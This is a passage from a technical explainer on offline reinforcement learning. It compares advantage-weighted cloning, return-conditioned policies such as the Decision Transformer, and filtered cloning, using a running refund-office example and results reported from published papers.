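The order matters because the exponential function curves upwards. Weighting each example by its own return gives an action an average weight proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\exp(G/\lambda)]$, which exceeds $\exp(\mathbb{E}[G]/\lambda)$ whenever returns vary. For normally distributed returns with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the logarithm of this average is $m/\lambda + \sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$. The second term favours actions with more variable returns, and it grows faster than the first as the temperature $\lambda$ falls.

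*Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which weighting by single returns and weighting by averaged returns lead to opposite choices. One option gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other always gives 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded choices are the gamble. With single returns, the policy chooses the gamble more often at every temperature, including 62% of the time at 0.2 and 88% at 0.05. With averaged returns, it chooses the sure reward 79% of the time at 0.2 and nearly always at 0.05.

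Peng and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, which arises because they use one recorded episode in place of an average over several past policies. They report that the method works well anyway, but they tested it on simulated robots whose movements have largely predictable results, so there was probably little luck to average out. Luck often plays a larger part in human records, since the outcome of a claim or a sale depends on many things the person didn't control.

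The usual way to average is to train a second kind of value network, $\hat{Q}(s,a)$, which predicts the return from the situation and the action together. This network pools outcomes across similar cases. The advantage is its prediction for the recorded action minus its average prediction over the policy's actions. If the network memorises how each claim turned out instead of pooling outcomes, its predictions are the same as the single returns, and the policy falls back to 73%.

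### What the variants change

The members of the family all clone recorded actions with weights, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

| Method | Weight on a recorded action | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | Exponential of the return | Observed return, with no value subtracted |
| AWR | Exponential of the advantage, capped | Observed return, minus the behaviour policy's value |
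| Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) | Exponential of the advantage | Learned $\hat{Q}$ for the policy in training |
| Critic-regularised regression | Exponential of the advantage, or 1 if positive and 0 if not | Learned $\hat{Q}$ for the policy in training |
| Implicit Q-learning | Exponential of the advantage | $\hat{Q}$ and $\hat{V}$ learned from recorded actions only |

Subtracting the value matters most when some cases are harder than others. Suppose again that simple claims pass 90% of the time and disputed ones 30%. Without a baseline, exponentiating the expected return at a temperature of 0.2 gives a typical simple claim $\exp(0.6/0.2) \approx 20$ times the weight of a typical disputed one. Subtracting the value gives a typical claim of either kind an advantage of zero and a weight of 1. This reduces the problem that a single filtering threshold has with hard cases. Peng and colleagues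 found that AWR performed noticeably worse without the baseline.

AWR values an action on the assumption that the recorded people carry on as before. Suppose clerks sometimes ask for a photo of damaged goods but look at it only half the time. AWR then credits the request with half of its possible benefit. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) instead values an action on the assumption that the policy in training chooses what happens next. It trains $\hat{Q}$ by bootstrapping, which means that the target for one step is the reward plus the network's own prediction for the next step, using an action from that policy. Once the policy has learned to look at photos, the value of asking for one goes up. Critic-regularised regression, which Wang and colleagues developed at about the same time, does nearly the same thing. It also offers an all-or-nothing weight, which in the refund office would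 keep all 60 claims where the clerk read the file, including the 6 that failed, and drop all 40 approvals where the clerk did not.

Bootstrapping can go wrong when the policy picks an action that nobody took, because the network must estimate that action's value without data, and the estimate feeds into the targets for earlier steps. Implicit Q-learning avoids this by training only on recorded actions. It fits $\hat{V}$ with a weighted squared error that pulls the estimate towards the better actions in the data. A common setting gives errors a weight of 0.7 when the action is better than the estimate and 0.3 when it is worse. In the refund office, this raises the estimated value of a new claim from 0.74 to 0.81, closer to the 0.90 that comes from always reading. Both advantages shift equally, so the choice at this step stays the same, but in a longer episode the higher value carries back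 to earlier decisions.

The published scores for these methods are now mostly of historical interest and come largely from machine-made data. In 2019, AWR scored 3,405 on a simulated hopping robot that could keep practising, while reward-weighted regression scored 605. On fixed recordings of trained agents, AWR did as well as those agents or better. A year later, Wang and colleagues compared exponential and all-or-nothing weights on fixed datasets. On a running humanoid, exponential weights scored 586, all-or-nothing weights 412 and plain cloning 382. On the easier task of keeping a two-legged walker upright, all-or-nothing weights scored highest at 881, followed by exponential weights at 797 and cloning at 386. Nair and colleagues did use human data, including 25 demonstrations for each of several simulated hand tasks, but they added 500 episodes from a clone and then let the robot practise,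 so most of their comparisons are weak evidence about learning from a fixed record.

### Errors in the value estimate

An error in an action's estimated advantage changes the action's weight. Overestimating the advantage by 0.1 multiplies the weight by 1.6 at a temperature of 0.2 and by 7.4 at 0.05. Results therefore depend heavily on how developers train the value network. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a tuned version of critic-regularised regression lost 20.8% of its performance without double Q-learning, which trains two value networks to curb overestimates, and 16.5% without layer normalisation, a standard way to keep a network's internal signals in range.

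Small errors in the advantage estimates also matter when the weights are all-or-nothing. Grigsby and Qi tracked the estimates during training and found that most were close to zero, where random fluctuations determine whether the learner keeps or drops an action. An exponential weight is less sensitive to this noise because it changes little when an estimate moves from just below zero to just above it.

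Mei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement*, describe another way the estimates can become inaccurate. Their model generates robot actions together with a prediction of how likely those actions are to succeed. If the advantage weights apply to both parts of the training loss, failed actions lose most of their influence on the success predictions, and the model becomes overconfident about the actions that fail. Mei and colleagues therefore apply the weights only to the action part.

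They trained on 200 expert demonstrations and 100 robot attempts for each of five simulated household tasks. Cloning all the data succeeded 31.0% of the time, and cloning only the successes 31.6%. Their method reached 39.6% when it generated five candidate actions at each decision and executed the one with the highest predicted success, but 34.6% with a single candidate. On 500 trials, that 3-point lead over cloning only the successes is about one standard error, so the weighting itself may have added little.

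### Temperature and effective sample size

A low temperature concentrates the weight on a few examples. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of examples when all weights are the same and falls to 1 when a single example has all the weight. If advantages follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective share of the data at temperature $\lambda$ is $\exp(-\sigma^2/\lambda^2)$. This share is 37% when the temperature equals $\sigma$ and less than 2% when the temperature is half that.

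The right temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a setting that suits one task can work badly on another. Grigsby and Qi tried nine combinations of temperature and scaling method on simulated robots. One combination had the highest score on the two-legged walker (4,509) but the lowest on the hopping robot (26, compared with 3,622 for the best). They found so little pattern across tasks that they used all-or-nothing weights in the rest of their experiments.

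All-or-nothing weights have no temperature to set, but they can discard most of the data. Grigsby and Qi found that their value networks typically gave more than half of the recorded actions a negative advantage, and sometimes 90%. They therefore drew training examples in proportion to estimated advantage, so that each batch contained mostly usable actions. With this change, agents learned well from data in which poor samples outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1. However, the poor samples came from less capable agents, and people's mistakes may be harder to distinguish from their good work.

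### Missing actions and mixed strategies

As with filtering, an action that is absent from the data stays at probability zero. If no clerk ever phones the courier about a missing parcel, the policy won't either, whatever the temperature. This restriction is also useful, because a method that searches for the action with the highest predicted value may choose one that nobody tried and that the value network overrates. Weighted cloning avoids this by training only on actions that people took.

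It can still combine those actions badly. Suppose a customer receives a broken £100 lamp. Half the clerks refund the full £100, and the other half refund nothing but send a replacement. Both actions pass the audit and get equal weight. If the policy outputs a single amount and trains on squared error, it refunds £50, which matches neither approach. A policy that outputs a bell curve has the same problem, because the best-fitting curve peaks between the two amounts.

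The cause is the direction of the KL divergence in the final fitting step. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta)$ becomes very large if $\pi_\theta$ gives almost no probability to actions that $\pi^*$ takes often, so a policy with one peak has to cover every good strategy. The reverse divergence would let it concentrate on one of them, but Nair and colleagues point out that methods using the reverse direction have to model the behaviour policy explicitly, and one reason to use weighted cloning was to avoid this. The more common solution is a policy that can represent several peaks, such as a diffusion or flow model. These models turn random noise into an action, so different noise can lead to different strategies.

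### Steering a policy towards the better demonstrations

*AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies advantage weights to a policy of this kind. Its method, advantage-weighted latent steering, freezes a flow model that has already learned to clone the demonstrations and trains a small network to adjust the random noise fed into it. Training minimises the weighted squared distance between the resulting actions and the recorded ones. Implicit Q-learning supplies the advantages.

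To avoid tuning the temperature for each task, Tang and colleagues rescale the advantages in every training batch to run from 0 to 1 and use a temperature of one third. The largest weight is then about 20 times the smallest, and a batch of 256 examples has an effective size of at least 46. On four simulated hand tasks, the success rate with rescaling stayed between roughly 58% and 62% across a tenfold range of temperatures, while without it the rate never exceeded about 49%. However, rescaling stretches the differences in a batch to the full range even when they are mostly noise.

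Across 12 simulated tasks, the method raised average success from 58.4% to 65.4%. On the four hand tasks, the full method scored 62.2%. It scored about 56% with equal weights and about 55% with the advantages shuffled among the examples, no better than cloning. Keeping only the half of the demonstrations with the highest average advantage, and weighting them equally, scored about 60%, so most of the benefit came from identifying the better demonstrations. The starting point mattered as much as the weights. When Tang and colleagues started from the best-scoring version of the clone, success was only 54%. They attribute this to long training, which makes the model less responsive to its noise and so harder to steer.

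Tang and colleagues also tested data of mixed quality. They produced the poor demonstrations by adding random disturbances to a trained machine expert's movements until its success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 20%. The value network received no information about which demonstrations were disturbed, yet clean actions received 2.1 to 2.6 times the weight of disturbed ones on average. Success fell for every method as the share of disturbed demonstrations grew, but it stayed highest with advantage weighting. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances lack the structure of human errors, such as hesitations, repeated grasps and indirect routes.

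A separate test on real robot arms used human recordings, with 70 remotely operated demonstrations for each of five tasks. The steered policy succeeded in 65 of 100 trials and the clone in 45. Two methods that push towards actions with high predicted value succeeded in 51 and 50. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the steered policy's lead over the clone was statistically significant. The demonstrations had succeeded, so the labels mainly distinguished quick successes from slow ones.

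For one of these tasks, inserting a tube, Tang and colleagues marked the flawed steps in all 70 demonstrations by hand. They then checked how many of those steps fell in the lower half of their own demonstration by estimated advantage, where 50% would be expected by chance. The share was 71% for hesitations and 64% for detours, both of which delay success, but only 51% for jerky movements. A jerk that doesn't delay success doesn't reduce the return, so the value network can't learn from success labels to score it lower.

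## Conditioning a policy on a high return

A return-conditioned policy trains on all 100 refund claims at full weight, including the failed ones that filtering deletes and advantage weighting makes less influential. It receives the audit result as an extra input, so it learns how the clerks handled claims that passed and how they handled claims that failed. When the company uses the policy, it always sets that input to "passed".

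*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) justifies training on poor episodes by treating them as correct examples of how to get a poor return. For example, a careless approval that failed its audit shows how people fail. The outcome label lets the policy learn from that approval without confusing how people fail with how they pass.

### From commands to the Decision Transformer

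The idea appeared in several papers in December 2019. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) named it for its reversal of ordinary reinforcement learning, which predicts rewards from actions. The upside-down version predicts actions from commands to get a certain amount of reward within a certain time. Any stretch of recorded behaviour shows how to carry out one such command. For example, if a clerk earned 30 points over five steps, the record shows one way to earn 30 points in five steps. A stretch can start and end anywhere, so an episode of 1,000 steps gives about half a million examples.

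In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues turned this into a working algorithm. Like Kumar and colleagues, they mainly studied agents that keep practising and collect better episodes as they improve.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed records. They used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and presented each episode to it as a sequence:

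$$G_0, s_0, a_0, G_1, s_1, a_1, \dots, G_T, s_T, a_T$$

where $G_t$ is the return-to-go. The network sees only the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ items. For most of the simulated robots $K$ was 20, and for Atari video games it was 30 or 50. One layer for each kind of item converts it into a vector, to which the model adds a learned code for the time step. The network then predicts each action from everything up to and including the current situation. The loss is the usual cloning loss.

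In training, the return-to-go comes from the record. At run time nobody knows it yet, so the developer chooses a target return and the policy works in a loop:

1. Set the return-to-go to the target and observe the first situation.
2. Feed the last $K$ steps to the network, which outputs an action.
3. Carry out the action, then observe the reward and the next situation.
4. Subtract the reward from the return-to-go, add the new values to the sequence and return to step 2, until the episode ends.

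Suppose the auditor gives up to 40 points for checking a claim and up to 60 for the decision, and the target is 95. If the policy earns 38 points for the check, the target for the decision drops to 57. This only works if scores arrive during the episode. If the audit takes place weeks later, the target stays at 95.

The history made a large difference on some Atari games. When Chen and colleagues cut it to a single step, the score fell from 106 to 2.5 on Pong and from 268 to 74 on Breakout, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. They suggest that earlier actions help the network identify which of the recorded policies it is imitating. In the refund office, the first few steps of a claim might similarly indicate whether a careful or a careless clerk was handling it.

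A transformer isn't essential, though. *RvS*, short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), used a plain network with two hidden layers. Its only inputs were the current situation and the average reward wanted over the rest of the episode. Across 12 datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping, its average score was 54.7, compared with 57.0 for the Decision Transformer.

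### Why asking for success gives the same policy as filtering

When the labels record only success or failure, a policy conditioned on success imitates what people did in the episodes that succeeded. Filtered cloning learns the same behaviour when its filter keeps all the successes and nothing else, so Bayes' theorem gives both policies the same formula. In the refund office, both read 73% of files. The two policies also match at every step of a longer episode, provided that they see the same information, because the only reward comes at the end and the remaining target stays at 1 until then.

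The company could also condition the policy on failing the audit. The policy would then read 23% of files, because the clerks read the file in 6 of the 26 claims that failed. It would still pass 59% of audits, since half of all unread approvals pass. When luck affects the outcome, the return a policy gets can be very different from the return it was conditioned on.

For graded returns, Srivastava and colleagues write the policy as a ratio of counts. Leaving out the time limit that they also include, it is

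$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{N(s, a, g)}{N(s, g)}$$

where $N(s, g)$ counts the times people were in situation $s$ and went on to earn exactly $g$, and $N(s, a, g)$ counts those in which they took action $a$ first. Choosing a target therefore amounts to filtering the record down to the steps that led to that return. The developer just does the filtering at run time instead of before training.

Kumar and colleagues connect the method to advantage-weighted regression. They start from a similar problem but apply it to whole episodes, so the solution multiplies the probability of each episode by $\exp(R/\lambda)$. The probability of an episode is the probability of its return times the probability of the episode given that return. The exponential depends only on the return, so it changes only the first of these:

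$$p^*(R) \propto p_\beta(R)\,\exp\left(\frac{R}{\lambda}\right), \qquad p^*(\tau \mid R) = p_\beta(\tau \mid R)$$

The policy can clone every episode with equal weight, as long as the targets at run time come from $p^*(R)$. In the refund office, with a temperature of 0.2, the target is success 99.8% of the time and the policy reads 73% of files. This matches advantage-weighted regression on single outcomes, because neither method averages over similar claims. Kumar and colleagues found that conditioning a policy on estimated advantages worked better than conditioning it on returns.

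### What failed episodes could teach

Return conditioning matches filtering exactly only with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it. With less data, return conditioning might do better, because people who fail still do most things correctly. A clerk whose decision fails the audit has usually found the right customer, opened the right screens and filled in the form. If only 20 disputed claims ended well, a filtered clone has to learn the whole procedure from those 20, whereas a return-conditioned policy can learn the shared steps from every disputed claim and use the label only where successes and failures differ.

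But the policy also has more to learn, since it must model bad behaviour as well as good. Emmons and colleagues found that their best networks were generally larger than those common in imitation learning. The network may also learn to ignore the return, which reduces the method to ordinary behavioural cloning. To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's internal signals by a representation of the target return, which worked much better than adding the target as one more input.

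The Atari results in the original Decision Transformer paper are the best evidence that failed episodes help. Chen and colleagues trained on 1% of the recordings of an agent learning each game. They compared the Decision Transformer with behaviour-cloning models trained on the best 10%, 25% and 40% of this data and on all of it, using the same settings for every model.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Best of the three filtered clones | Clone of all the data |
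|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Filtering made the clone worse in all four games, presumably because it left too little data. The Decision Transformer beat every clone in three of the four. Each score is an average of only three training runs, and on Breakout the runs differed by nearly 100 points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

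The Decision Transformer's advantage disappeared when data were plentiful. On simulated robots, Chen and colleagues report that it scored 56.1 on average, while cloning the best 10% of the data scored 56.7.

*Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* also reports a small experiment that tests the claim more directly. An agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. The recordings came from random actions, which succeed about 3% of the time, so 1,000 episodes contained only about 30 successes. The Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time, and a policy cloned from the successes alone succeeded 69.9% of the time. With 10,000 episodes the figures were 94.6% and 95.1%. Including hundreds of failures therefore raised the success rate by about two percentage points at most, even when successes were scarce. The failures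 may have helped so little because they were random wandering, whereas a clerk's failed claim probably has more in common with a successful one.

Emmons and colleagues report a case where return conditioning did much worse than filtering. A four-legged robot had to reach a particular place in a maze, and the labels recorded only whether it got there. On four datasets from the larger mazes, a policy cloned from only the successful episodes scored between 28 and 42. The Decision Transformer never scored above 1, their own return-conditioned network never scored above 8, and a policy cloned from all the episodes scored 0. In theory, filtering for success and conditioning on it should have produced the same policy. The most likely explanation is that successes were so rare that the networks could fit nearly all the data without using the label.

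The same plain network scored much better, between 32 and 67, when Emmons and colleagues conditioned it on a location instead of a return. Every episode ends somewhere, so even a failed one shows how to reach some part of the maze. However, this method requires knowing in advance which location counts as success, and an auditor's mark on a refund claim doesn't provide anything similar.

### Adding filtered cloning to the comparison

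In *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) compared the Decision Transformer with plain cloning and conservative Q-learning, which learns action values by bootstrapping and holds down its estimates for actions that nobody recorded. They used recordings of simulated walking, running and hopping from D4RL, a widely used data collection. With the original rewards, conservative Q-learning averaged 83.6 and the Decision Transformer 77.5. They then moved each episode's rewards to its last step, to imitate a task where the score arrives only at the end. The Decision Transformer now averaged 76.6, conservative Q-learning 40.8 and plain cloning 38.7. Bhargava and colleagues think late rewards hurt conservative Q-learning because it has to pass information about them back through many steps, while the Decision Transformer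 receives the return-to-go at every step.

They also used two simulated robot-arm tasks from Robomimic, Mandlekar and colleagues' collection. The Decision Transformer succeeded 88% of the time, plain cloning 57% and conservative Q-learning 30%. In a separate test, removing the return from the transformer's input cut its success rate from 96% to 78% at lifting a cube and from 93% to 49% at moving a can. Most of the gain over cloning thus came from the label rather than the type of network.

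These results show that outcome labels are useful, but a filtered clone uses them too, and the main comparison didn't include one. In another experiment, Bhargava and colleagues sorted the D4RL episodes by return and trained on the best or worst part of the data. Cloning did best on the top 20–40%, which is in effect filtered cloning, and got much worse when they added the rest. The Decision Transformer needed about the top 20% to reach its best score and didn't get worse with more data. So a filter can protect a policy from bad episodes, as the return input does.

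Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, closely followed the same set-up and added the missing method. Their filter kept the top 10% of episodes on D4RL and the successful episodes on Robomimic. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered data.

| Method | D4RL, reward at the end | Robomimic success rate |
|---|---|---|
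| Plain cloning | 38.7 | 0.45 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 40.8 | 0.30 |
| Decision Transformer | 75.4 | 0.86 |
| Filtered cloning | 78.2 | 0.89 |
| Filtered Decision Transformer | 72.9 | 0.91 |

Filtered cloning beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine D4RL datasets and on both Robomimic tasks, with about half the parameters and about a third of the training time. Omori and colleagues give an explanation similar to the Bayes argument. They reason that a success label only identifies which episodes are good, so the transformer's policy should resemble a filtered clone.

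Filtered cloning's lead over the Decision Transformer is small and depends heavily on one dataset, recordings of a hopping robot made while an agent was learning, where the scores were 93.5 and 71.6. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks from 2.8 points to less than half a point. Bhargava and colleagues' own runs of the Decision Transformer also averaged slightly higher, at 76.6. It seems safest to conclude that the two methods perform about equally well on these data and that filtering takes less compute.

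Comparing the Decision Transformer with its filtered version tests more directly whether failures help, because the network stays the same and only the data change. On D4RL, removing the low-return episodes lowered the transformer's average score from 75.4 to 72.9, which suggests that they did help. But scores on a single dataset typically varied by about 11 points between training runs, and on Robomimic removing the failures raised the success rate from 0.86 to 0.91. Even with the low-return episodes, the transformer did not beat a smaller network trained without them. They may have helped only by preventing the overfitting that can occur when a large network trains on a tenth of the data.

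All the data in Omori and colleagues' comparison came from reinforcement-learning agents of varying skill. In such data, a low return often comes from an agent that was bad at everything it did. A person who fails may have made only one mistake, so deleting human failures could discard more useful behaviour. The ranking of the methods may therefore not hold for human data. When Bhargava and colleagues used human demonstrations, plain cloning did best.

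### Choosing the target return

With success labels, the obvious target is success. Omori and colleagues call 1 the natural choice, although their list of settings gives 120 for Robomimic, the value Bhargava and colleagues had used. There is no obvious target for graded scores. Chen and colleagues based their targets on an expert's performance for most robots, but used half of that for the running robot because its recordings had lower returns. For Atari, they used either the highest return in the data or five times that.

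They describe cloning the best X% as unrealistic, because finding the right X means trying out several policies on the task. The same objection applies to the target return, which Emmons and colleagues tuned for every task. On a dataset that mixed a mediocre walker with an expert one, a target of 100 produced a return of about 70, while a target of 110 produced about 105. The policy could imitate either walker but nothing in between. Nobody could have predicted this jump beforehand, and Emmons and colleagues leave open how to choose a target without test runs.

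A single target also works poorly when some cases are harder than others. Suppose again that careful work scores 95 on simple claims and 70 on disputed ones, while careless work scores 80 and 40. A target of 95 suits simple claims, but no disputed claim has scored that high. A target of 70 suits disputed claims, but even careless work on simple claims scores 80. In both cases the network has to extrapolate to a combination of claim type and score that was not in its training data.

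Asking for a minimum return instead of an exact one can make the policy less sensitive to the choice of target. Schmidhuber suggests adding a "more than" command and training the policy on thresholds below the returns people achieved. An episode that earned 80 is then also an example of earning more than 40, 60 or 70. This provides more training examples for each command, but the policy must still account for what counts as a high return in the current situation.

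Other methods derive the target from the data. Srivastava and colleagues use the average return of the best recent episodes, which assumes the agent can repeat those returns. Kumar and colleagues fit a bell curve that favours high returns and set the target one standard deviation above its mean. When the policy conditions on the total return, neither approach accounts for how hard the current case is.

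In a small experiment on finding short routes through a network of 20 points, Chen and colleagues let the target return depend on the situation. Their model learned from 1,000 random walks to predict the return-to-go as well as the action. At run time, they multiplied the predicted probability of each return by a factor that favoured high returns and used the result to choose the target. The model's routes were nearly as short as possible.

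The exponential factor from Kumar and colleagues' derivation could serve the same purpose in the refund office. Suppose careful and careless work are equally common and the temperature is 10 points. The target would then be 95 for 82% of simple claims and 70 for 95% of disputed ones, so each kind of claim would usually get a suitable target. But the factor also gives extra weight to high scores that were due to luck. If one disputed claim in a hundred scored 100 because the missing parcel turned up, the target would be 100 for 28% of disputed claims.

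## When a good return does not mean a good decision

When a disputed claim scores 100 only because the missing parcel turned up, filtering and return conditioning both lead the policy to copy the clerk's work. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) analyses how far such luck can mislead a policy and describes two limits that remain even when luck plays no part.

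### How far a policy can fall short of its target

Let $f(s)$ be the target return in situation $s$, and let $J(\pi_f)$ be the average return that the policy gets when it runs with those targets. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(s_0)\right] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

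The left-hand side is the gap between the return asked for and the return obtained. On the right:

- $H$ is the length of the episode in steps.
- $\epsilon$ is the chance of a random outcome. Each action has a usual result in each situation, and anything else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- $\alpha$ is the return coverage. From every starting situation, the recorded people reached exactly the target return with probability at least $\alpha$.

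The theorem also assumes that the target falls by each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

If nothing is random except the starting situation, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy gets exactly the return it is asked for. This is because the same actions in the same order, from the same starting situation, always lead to the same return, and the policy only produces sequences of actions that reached the target in the record. If the target is the best return achievable from each starting situation, the policy is optimal.

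This guarantee weakens as the ratio $\epsilon/\alpha$ grows. If people reach a target 10% of the time ($\alpha = 0.1$) and random outcomes occur 1% of the time ($\epsilon = 0.01$), up to a tenth of the episodes that reached the target may have done so by luck. The factor $H^2$ appears because a random outcome can occur at any of $H$ steps and reduce the return by up to $H$ points. With these numbers, the gap is at most 0.12 in a one-step task. In a ten-step task the bound is 12, which guarantees nothing because an episode is worth at most 10 points.

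Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a simple example to show that the ratio $\epsilon/\alpha$ isn't an artefact of the proof. The task has a single action, which pays 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise nothing. Even when the policy is conditioned on a return of 1, its average return is still $\epsilon$.

### Why asking for more can give less

Suppose clerks phone the courier on 10 of 100 disputed claims, and 9 of those 10 pass the audit. They guess on the other 90, and 9 of those pass. Phoning succeeds 90% of the time and guessing 10%, but half of the 18 successes came from guessing. A policy conditioned on success therefore phones half the time and passes 50% of audits, although always phoning would pass 90%.

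This is Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example with $\epsilon = 0.1$. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Changing the target would not help either, because the only other recorded return is 0, and a policy conditioned on it phones about 1% of the time and passes 11% of audits. Still, conditioning on success is a large improvement on the clerks, who pass only 18%, and Russo proved that exact conditioning on success can never lower the success rate. Conditioning falls short here because the clerks' guessing habit exactly offsets the advantage of phoning.

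With graded returns, the policy can perform worse than the recorded behaviour. Suppose that people play safe in 90 episodes, each of which returns 1, and gamble in another 10. Each gamble has a 10% chance of returning 3 and otherwise returns 0, so a gamble returns 0.3 on average.

| Target return | What the policy does | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain cloning) | Gambles 10% of the time | 0.93 |
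| 1 | Never gambles | 1.00 |
| 3 | Always gambles | 0.30 |

Asking for 3 gives a lower average return than asking for nothing. This is consistent with Russo's proof, because the chance of getting 3 rises from 1% to 10%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that conditioning on a high return selects actions with a high upper tail instead of a high expectation.

Developers can easily mistake a lucky return for a good decision, because they often set the target to the highest return in the data. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a choice between a guaranteed return of 10 and a 1% chance of 100. The highest recorded return is 100, so a policy conditioned on 100 takes the gamble, even though it returns only 1 on average.

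Luck includes the behaviour of other people. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a game may come from facing a weak opponent. One earlier method conditions on the return a policy would get against the strongest opponent, but its estimates are accurate only when the game itself has no randomness. In the refund office, a lenient auditor would have the same effect as a weak opponent.

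The Decision Transformer's good benchmark results are little evidence of how well it would do on tasks like these. Paster, McIlraith and Ba note in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that most of the usual tests, including the simulated robots and Atari games, are close to deterministic. Replaying a promising sequence of actions often works there, but it works less well in a conversation or in traffic, where the outcome also depends on things the learner can't control or see.

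### Combining parts of different episodes

Even when luck plays no part, the best course of action may be one that nobody in the record followed from start to finish. Suppose customers who claim through an app attach a photo of the damaged goods. Clerks always look at these photos, and the claims pass. Customers who claim by telephone send no photo at first. Half the time, clerks ask for one, but they never look at it when it arrives, and every telephone claim fails. The best way to handle a telephone claim is to ask for a photo and then look at it. The record contains both steps, but never in the same episode.

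Combining them is called stitching, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a similarly structured example to show that return conditioning can't stitch in general. No telephone claim ever passed, so the data has no example of one with a return of 1. With a target of 0, the policy asks for a photo half the time. The target is still 0 when the photo arrives, so the policy ignores the photo, as the clerks did. Switching the target to 1 when the photo arrives would let the policy succeed half the time. But a Decision Transformer, which also takes the earlier steps as input, would still fail, because the clerk ignored the photo in every recorded history that began with a telephone call.

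A neural network might still extrapolate correctly to a return it has never seen. To test this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained policies to steer a dot around a wall to a goal. Some recordings started where the policy would start and led upwards, and others started at the side and led to the goal. Emmons and colleagues' plain network, which sees only the current situation, did almost as well as value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. Brandfonbrener and colleagues then added recordings that went from the start in a different direction. With these, the plain network also failed, doing no better than filtered cloning. It had apparently succeeded the first time by following the most common route until it reached a place where the return was informative.

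As recently as August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warned that pure sequence modelling may not be enough when good behaviour requires combining fragments of different episodes.

### When useful returns are too rare

The second limit concerns return coverage. Suppose a task offers two routes. On the good route, the right action at each step earns 1 point, but people take it only 10% of the time. On the bad route, the right action earns half a point, and people take it half the time. On both routes, people earn no more points after their first mistake.

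Earning $k$ points on the good route takes $k$ correct actions, which has probability proportional to $0.1^k$. On the bad route it takes $2k$ correct actions, with probability proportional to $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. An episode that earned 3 points is therefore about 16 times as likely to have taken the bad route as the good one. Only returns above $H/2$, which the bad route cannot reach, indicate the good route. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that these returns occur with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$. For $H = 20$ steps, that is at most one episode in ten billion, even though every action has a fully predictable result.

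Brandfonbrener and colleagues also trained networks on a less extreme version, in which a dot had to reach a goal in the centre of a plane. The recordings were 100 random walks that drifted towards one corner. When the reward rose gradually near the goal, return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning. These policies had difficulty when only the goal gave a reward. The researchers then surrounded the goal with a ring in which the dot lost a point at every step. Most walks that reached the goal had spent enough steps in the ring to have negative returns. No return-conditioned policy learned to get a positive return, although some of the recorded walks reached the goal.

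### What value-based methods need instead

Value-based methods avoid both limits because they learn from individual steps. Dynamic programming computes the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. From app claims, it computes that having a photo on file has a value of 1, so it assigns the same value to asking a telephone customer for a photo, even if every clerk who asked then failed the audit. Bootstrapping applies the same method with neural networks.

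Brandfonbrener and colleagues quote a guarantee for one such method that requires the data to cover the situations and actions of the best policy, which can be much easier than covering its returns. The guarantee does not require predictable outcomes or a well-chosen target, but it does assume that the value network can represent the result of every update the method makes. This assumption is hard to check, and value-based methods are often unstable in practice.

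Return conditioning has the simpler training objective, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee for it improves slowly with more data. The part of the bound that depends on the number of episodes shrinks as the inverse fourth root of that number, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many episodes. The bound is also inversely proportional to the return coverage. They don't know whether a faster rate is possible.

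In the experiments, value-based methods did better on most datasets, especially where a robot had to combine partial routes through a maze. But the Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods on 25 human recordings of a simulated hand handling a pen. The value-based methods' performance recovered on 5,000 recordings of an expert policy.

Filtering has nearly the same guarantee as return conditioning. If a filter keeps the best $x$% of episodes and $g_x$ is the lowest return it keeps, then

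$$g_x - J(\pi_x) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_x} + 2\right)H^2$$

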